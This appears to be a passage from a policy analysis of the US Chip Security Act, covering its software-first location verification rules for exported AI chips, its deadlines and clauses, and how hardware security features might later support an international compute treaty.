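The states could relax the schedule by allowing large training runs only on accelerators with the feature. The treaty would then require only enough of these accelerators for the permitted runs, which might be a few data centres' worth, and could start long before they provided 80% of the world's computing power. All other chips would need inspectors, restricted networks or retrofitted devices from the first day. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar order, in which states start with methods that are closer to ready and replace insecure chips over a longer period.

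## What a software-first mandate gains and gives up

The Chip Security Act would require companies to use existing methods to show that exported AI chips have not been diverted, and would leave stronger methods to later studies. Starting with existing methods suits export enforcement because smugglers are moving chips now. It could cause problems for a treaty in the 2030s, because new circuits take years to reach data centres and the Act may give chip designers no reason to start on them.

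Congress had not published the final text by early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's annual defence bill, the NDAA, would include the Act. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times) reported that by November the Senate version included it, and that the Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers without endorsing them. Lawmakers circulated revised wording that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). People familiar with the talks then told Eastland that the bills had undergone "minimal changes" and that the whole package, which Congress would still have to pass, might appear within days.

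The most detailed recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) proposed for the House defence bill in June 2026. The law may differ from it, so the earlier versions are useful for showing which provisions have stayed the same and which have changed.

### What the June 2026 proposal would require

Within 210 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress which chip security mechanisms it planned to propose, with a timetable and directions for further research. It would publish proposed rules within 270 days and a final rule within a year. Chips that companies exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would then need a mechanism that reliably showed whether anyone had illegally diverted them.

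Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Purpose-built circuits that no accelerator yet contains would not meet that standard, so the first rule would have to rely on existing chip designs.

A software-first mandate might not rely on the chips at all. The original Senate bill defined a chip security mechanism in one sentence, without examples. Huizenga's version keeps the audits, company statements and timed pings of earlier drafts, and lets Commerce accept other methods. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends the audit option as a way to protect data centres that their owners keep offline. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification will be the main technique. GeoComply sells such checks, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the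 low cost of a ping makes the prediction reasonable.

The main duty has also become broader. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee required mechanisms that "implement location verification", and a version published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that August required a mechanism that "permits" it. By June 2026 the requirement was to show that a chip had not been diverted, which an auditor can do through an in-person inspection.

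The table compares three versions. The details for May 2025 and March 2026 come from Rehman, who claims no legal expertise but quotes the March text at length.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Duty to report failed checks or tampering | Within 180 days | The final rule must include one | The final rule may include one |
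| First study of enhancements | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring the enhancements | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may | Commerce may |

The wording on verification also changed. In March, Commerce had to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but by June it had to do so only as far as its own recommendations supported. The later wording gives Commerce more time and more discretion, especially over the second stage, when hardware would be introduced. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

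The June text also limits which chips the rule would reach. It does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States, which has about 72% of the world's AI computing power. An accelerator already installed in Malaysia would not clearly come under the main duty either, unless its owner moved or transferred it. Commerce would have a separate power to verify the ownership and location of chips already exported, but if it did not use that power, it would give up the main benefit of software checks.

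### A clause about "physical changes to hardware"

Huizenga's amendment includes "rules of construction", which govern how officials and courts should read the rest of it. One rule bars them from reading the amendment as directing the Secretary of Commerce to mandate a location verification mechanism "that requires physical changes to hardware".

Read literally, this does not order a hardware mandate, but it does not forbid one either. Commerce may still be free to impose one under some other authority. The amendment permits it to do so, without directing it to, by stating that Commerce "may" require enhanced mechanisms after studying them. Existing export law may also provide authority. The Congressional Budget Office notes that exporters of advanced AI chips already need licences, with no presumption that Commerce will grant them, so the department could presumably make a hardware feature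 a condition of some licences.

The Act's sponsors seem to think Commerce already has considerable power. In a letter that Senator Tom Cotton's office published, he and Huizenga asked the department to start requiring technical measures against diversion while Congress was still considering the bill.

A chip company would answer that the clause is pointless if Commerce can impose a hardware mandate anyway. The neighbouring rule about chips in the United States supports this answer, because it opens with the same words and Congress presumably means it as a real limit. Some of the Act's supporters also describe such rules as prohibitions. FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, wrote in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the March version's rule of construction "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund likewise treats the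 wording on kill-switches as an explicit ban.

The literal reading is better, but Commerce might hesitate to act on it. The amendment carries over section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which largely exempts export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so the main obstacle would probably be political. Officials who required new circuits would have to explain why a clause that supporters had presented as a safeguard didn't protect anyone.

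The wording has become slightly more favourable to checks that use existing silicon. In July 2025 the clause covered any "hardware-based location verification mechanism". A company could have argued that this included a signed ping, because the signature comes from a key in the chip. The June 2026 wording covers only mechanisms that need physical changes. If Nvidia had already built a better key store into a product for its own reasons, a rule that used it would require no hardware change and would fall outside the clause.

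The clause does not mention tamper protection. Each study of enhancements would have to examine ways to prevent "tampering, disabling, or other manipulating" of the chips, and those ways are not limited to software. A secure enclosure is hard to describe as a location mechanism because it protects everything inside it. A company would have a better argument against a hardened key store if its only purpose was to sign location replies.

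Another rule of construction concerns mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip and gives a kill-switch as an example. It plainly covers Petrie's embedded off-switches. It might also cover an enclosure that destroyed the chip when someone opened it, but an enclosure that only erased the signing key would leave the chip able to compute.

A tamper-proof meter of computing avoids both clauses, since it neither locates the chip nor stops it. But it is hard to find a reason for Commerce to require one. The studies would cover smuggling, compliance with export law, and unauthorised use or access. A meter might help detect a foreign company renting chips it was not allowed to use, but the amendment doesn't mention treaties. The July 2025 draft, a markup that mixes old and new wording, contains the phrase "workload verification methods". The June 2026 text does not, although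 a general provision would still let Commerce study other methods.

### The calendar after enactment

If the president signed the June version in mid-December 2026, the latest dates would be as follows.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports on the mechanisms it will propose | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required on exported chips | December 2027 |
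| First study of enhancements | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires enhancements from that study, if it chooses | December 2030 |
| Last of three further yearly studies | December 2031 |

As Rehman points out, these dates are the latest allowed, and Commerce could act much sooner. It could finish the study of enhancements in 2027 and require them the same year.

The last step in the first cycle sets a deadline for something Commerce may do but doesn't have to, so the power may expire if Commerce doesn't use it in time. If Commerce completed its first study in December 2028 and recommended a new key store, it would have until December 2030 to require one. A company could design, test and ship a new accelerator in those two years only if the work went unusually well. It's unclear from the text whether Commerce could adopt the rule by 2030 and set a later date for compliance.

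The yearly studies that follow might each open another two-year window, in which case a requirement could come as late as December 2033. If only the first study counts, Commerce would have a reason not to finish it too early, since the window would then open before the hardware was ready.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips would take 2 to 5 years, including the time for the chips to spread. That range can be added to each possible starting date.

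| When designers start | New chips in wide use |
|---|---|
| Enactment, December 2026 | December 2028 to December 2031 |
| Commerce's first report, July 2027 | July 2029 to July 2032 |
| First study of enhancements, December 2028 | December 2030 to December 2033 |
| Last date for requiring them, December 2030 | December 2032 to December 2035 |

Suppose again that a treaty takes effect in January 2032. Designers who started at enactment would be ready by then even on the slower estimate, but if they waited until Commerce ordered them to start in December 2030, they would be late even on the faster one.

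The difference between the first and last rows is four years. If AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the amount on chips without the feature would grow about 39-fold (2.5<sup>4</sup>) during that delay. At 1.3-fold a year, it would grow nearly threefold. Compute circuits would also change fully about twice in four years at the pace suggested by Rubin in 2026 and Feynman in 2028.

The hardware dates are all optimistic, because the two-year estimate is probably too short and the whole range assumes strong political support. The last row is pessimistic about companies, since a firm that expected a requirement might start work when Commerce published its plans. People who see the software rule as a first step disagree with those who fear it would be the last mainly over whether firms would expect such a requirement.

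### Why the first rule might lead to stronger ones

The plan has included a study of stronger mechanisms from the start. Senator Tom Cotton's office announced in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025) that the Act would direct the Commerce and Defense Departments to study promising mechanisms. The June version would require each yearly study to estimate the cost of defeating a mechanism on a large scale. Treaty designers badly need that figure. If extracting a key cost $50,000 a chip, for example, a smuggler would lose money on nearly every accelerator, but a government hiding a 10,000-chip training run might be willing to pay the $500 million.

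The reports to Congress would be unclassified, though Commerce could add a classified annex. Engineers outside government could therefore learn which attacks officials took seriously and where the existing chips fell short.

Commerce could also require companies to report every exported chip's location and current user, and keep a record of this information. Rehman wants Congress to make the record compulsory because it could help verify a treaty later. It would give inspectors a starting list, which software agents can't produce for chips that never report. But if computing power stayed distributed as it is now, a record limited to exports would omit at least 72% of it, because that share would be in the United States. It would also omit chips that China made for itself.

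Landmark servers and experience with false alarms would carry over more easily. So would human institutions, even if Commerce chose audits instead of pings. Avellar suggests that independent auditors could help the short-staffed Bureau of Industry and Security, but they would first need an accreditation system, which does not exist yet. Auditors who had spent five years counting accelerators in Malaysian data centres would be useful to a treaty body, but they would learn less under a poor audit rule. Rehman notes that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, and an owner who knows the date can move equipment before the auditor arrives.

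A working rule might also make later requirements easier to accept. Opponents now argue that location checks are untested. Once the rule had been in force for two years, officials could report how many smuggled chips they had caught, how many false alarms had occurred and how many sales companies had lost. If the results were good, a request for better key protection would look like maintenance of an existing system.

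There is some sign that legislators want to legislate further. Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Infobae, that the scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed had increased his colleagues' support for the Act. He was already planning the stricter licensing bill described earlier. His party, the Democrats, will control the House when he introduces it, having won at least 259 seats in November, according to Lau and colleagues. One congressman's plan is weak evidence that Congress will pass anything, but it gives opponents more reason to suspect that the first requirement will lead to others.

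### Why officials and companies might stop there

Once exporters complied with the rule, they could reasonably say that they had done what Congress asked. Chip companies would gain no extra sales from a tamper-proof meter, and Commerce's small staff would be busy running the existing scheme. The Congressional Budget Office expected the March version to create work for ten people, at an average cost of $240,000 each a year. They would write regulations, process licences and prepare reports, and would be unlikely to have much time left to manage the design of a new security processor.

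Nvidia already offers a cheap way to comply through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the software cannot identify smuggled chips on its own. If Commerce accepted the software without requiring a signed and timed reply from the chip, a weak check would become the legal standard. Companies that had paid for systems built around it would then resist replacing them.

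The history of the bill supports this worry more than the stepping-stone argument. Between May 2025 and March 2026, its drafters doubled the first deadline, delayed the study of enhancements by a year, and let Commerce choose whether to require them, which had been a duty. Both the July 2025 draft and the June version include a waiver. Under the June version, Commerce could suspend any requirement, with 30 days' notice to Congress, after finding, among other things, that the requirement unduly burdened American competitiveness. Commerce would find that easier to conclude about a new circuit that slowed a chip than about an occasional ping.

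There is also a technical reason why good software today could leave a treaty worse prepared. The delay-based check depends on attestation, which Erich Grunewald of IAPS described to Transformer as a feature of modern GPUs. The software looks quick and cheap now because Nvidia paid to put that feature into the silicon years before anyone required location checks. A government in 2032 will likewise have only the features that designers put into chips by about 2029, and customers have asked for confidential computing, not meters that report on their own training runs.

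Still, a software mandate can only delay hardware that someone would otherwise have built. In late 2026 no chip company had announced an accelerator with tamper-proof meters or embedded off-switches, and flexHEG had lost momentum for lack of customers. Dropping the Act would not automatically revive those projects. A law that demanded new circuits immediately would face the industry's strongest objection and might well fail.

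The stepping-stone argument is therefore good for records, servers and trained staff, which grow out of running a software check, but much weaker for circuits. Officials would learn a great deal from operating a ping for five years, but that would give Nvidia no reason to set aside chip area for a meter. The settling argument is right that this incentive is missing, but it would go too far to say that the software rule is the cause.

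### Trusted platform modules in personal computers

Personal computers offer a partial precedent. A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a security component that stores keys and records which code a computer loaded when it started. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, published version 1.2 of the TPM standard in 2003. Manufacturers put the modules mainly into business computers at first, and many owners never used them.

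Microsoft gave Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) a use with BitLocker, the disk encryption feature it introduced in Windows Vista. In July 2016 it began requiring manufacturers to include TPM 2.0 in most new Windows 10 computers. Five years later, when the component was already in several years of new machines, Microsoft made it an official requirement for Windows 11. Even so, many people with older computers could not officially upgrade.

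The TPM's history partly supports people who want to put circuits into chips early and decide later how to use them. Microsoft could not have required TPM 2.0 from ordinary users in 2021 if manufacturers had only started designing it then. The history also suggests that voluntary adoption would be far too slow for a treaty in the early 2030s, since 18 years passed between the 2003 standard and Windows 11.

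The precedent is less encouraging about how strong the hardware would be. Intel and AMD met the TPM 2.0 standard partly with firmware running on their ordinary processors, which many owners only had to switch on in the settings. This spread the feature cheaply, but one requirement then covered both separate security chips and firmware versions, which have different weaknesses. A rule that simply required "secure attestation" in accelerators could have the same result.

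Companies also had their own reason to want TPMs, which help encrypt a laptop's disk and so protect its data from thieves. Chip owners have no such reason to want a verification meter, which helps outsiders check on them. Microsoft could require TPMs because people wanted Windows. Commerce has similar leverage over foreign buyers, who want American chips, but the Act would give it none over American data centres. Built-in hardware might narrow that gap, because Nvidia generally sells the same accelerator designs at home and abroad. A circuit added for export would probably also be present in American chips, even if their owners left it switched off.

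### Requiring software now and preparing the next design

Governments can use both software checks and built-in silicon. They could require a signed, timed location check in 2027, pay for research on meters and tamper protection, and ask chip companies to prepare their next designs for features whose details aren't settled yet.

Reserving space in a chip by leaving a patch of silicon empty can make the design easier to revise later, since engineers would not have to rearrange everything around the new part, but the empty patch is useless in a finished chip. For the space to be useful in chips that reach customers, designers would have to fill it with working but dormant circuits, such as a counter that users cannot reset, spare fuses for keys that governments might later agree on, and a protected connection between them. Designers could also leave a slot on the server board for a guarantee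 processor, which would let the more disputed choices wait until after the accelerator was finished.

A sensible first list of required hardware would be short, starting with a hardened key store and a counter that can only go up. Both are fairly simple and also useful against theft and old firmware. A meter comes next because a later firmware update cannot add one. Thousands of off-switches should remain a research project until somebody has tested them, and the clause on kill-switches would make them hard to require anyway.

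Most of the cost can only be estimated roughly. Landmark servers might cost up to $12.5 million a year, according to an estimate that Transformer attributed to IAPS. If the research took 100 engineers three years, at a total cost of $400,000 each per year, it would cost $120 million. That is ten times the staff spending the Congressional Budget Office expected under the Act through 2031, but less than a sixth of the value of the processors Megaspeed imported in a single month. Making and attacking test chips would add to the research cost.

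Petrie estimated that 10,000 security blocks would need 0.5% of an H100's transistors. If the dormant circuits accounted for the same share of a $45,000 processor's price, they would add $225 per chip. That probably overstates the manufacturing cost, because the price includes memory, packaging and profit. It would understate the total cost if the circuits slowed the chip or delayed its launch, and a company racing to release a new accelerator each year would worry far more about a delay.

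Huizenga's amendment would permit most of this without a hardware mandate. It would require Commerce's July 2027 report to identify research that could make mechanisms more robust, and incentives to promote it. As part of the later studies, the department could "identify and support research activities" and develop incentives for companies to adopt enhancements. It could also vary requirements by region and company. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the March version covers staff but not chip research, which Congress would have to fund separately.

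The most useful incentive may be easier export licensing, which needs little money. Both sets of reports can recommend looser export controls for chips with better mechanisms, and the July 2025 draft mentioned faster licence processing as a possible reward. Commerce could announce in 2027 that accelerators with a hardened key store and a protected meter would qualify for easier licences in certain countries from 2030. That would create the missing demand for these circuits, because a company would gain sales by building them. It would also avoid the clause on physical changes, since no company would be required to make any.

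An announcement in July 2027 would come only seven months after enactment and could put the circuits in wide use between mid-2029 and mid-2032, on the estimates above. Chip companies would have to trust the offer for the roughly three years a design takes. A company that spent money on a meter in 2027 could lose its reward if a later administration opened the same markets to every chip or closed them altogether.

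Dormant circuits could contain flaws that attackers might exploit before governments had any use for the circuits. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about hidden functions in the H20, and openly describing functions as switched off would be unlikely to reassure them. Publishing the designs would help, and so would leaving the fuses for foreign keys blank until both sides could supervise the writing of the keys. But if China had no part in the specification before tape-out, its inspectors might still reject the meter, and the United States would have paid for silicon that only its own export officials could use.
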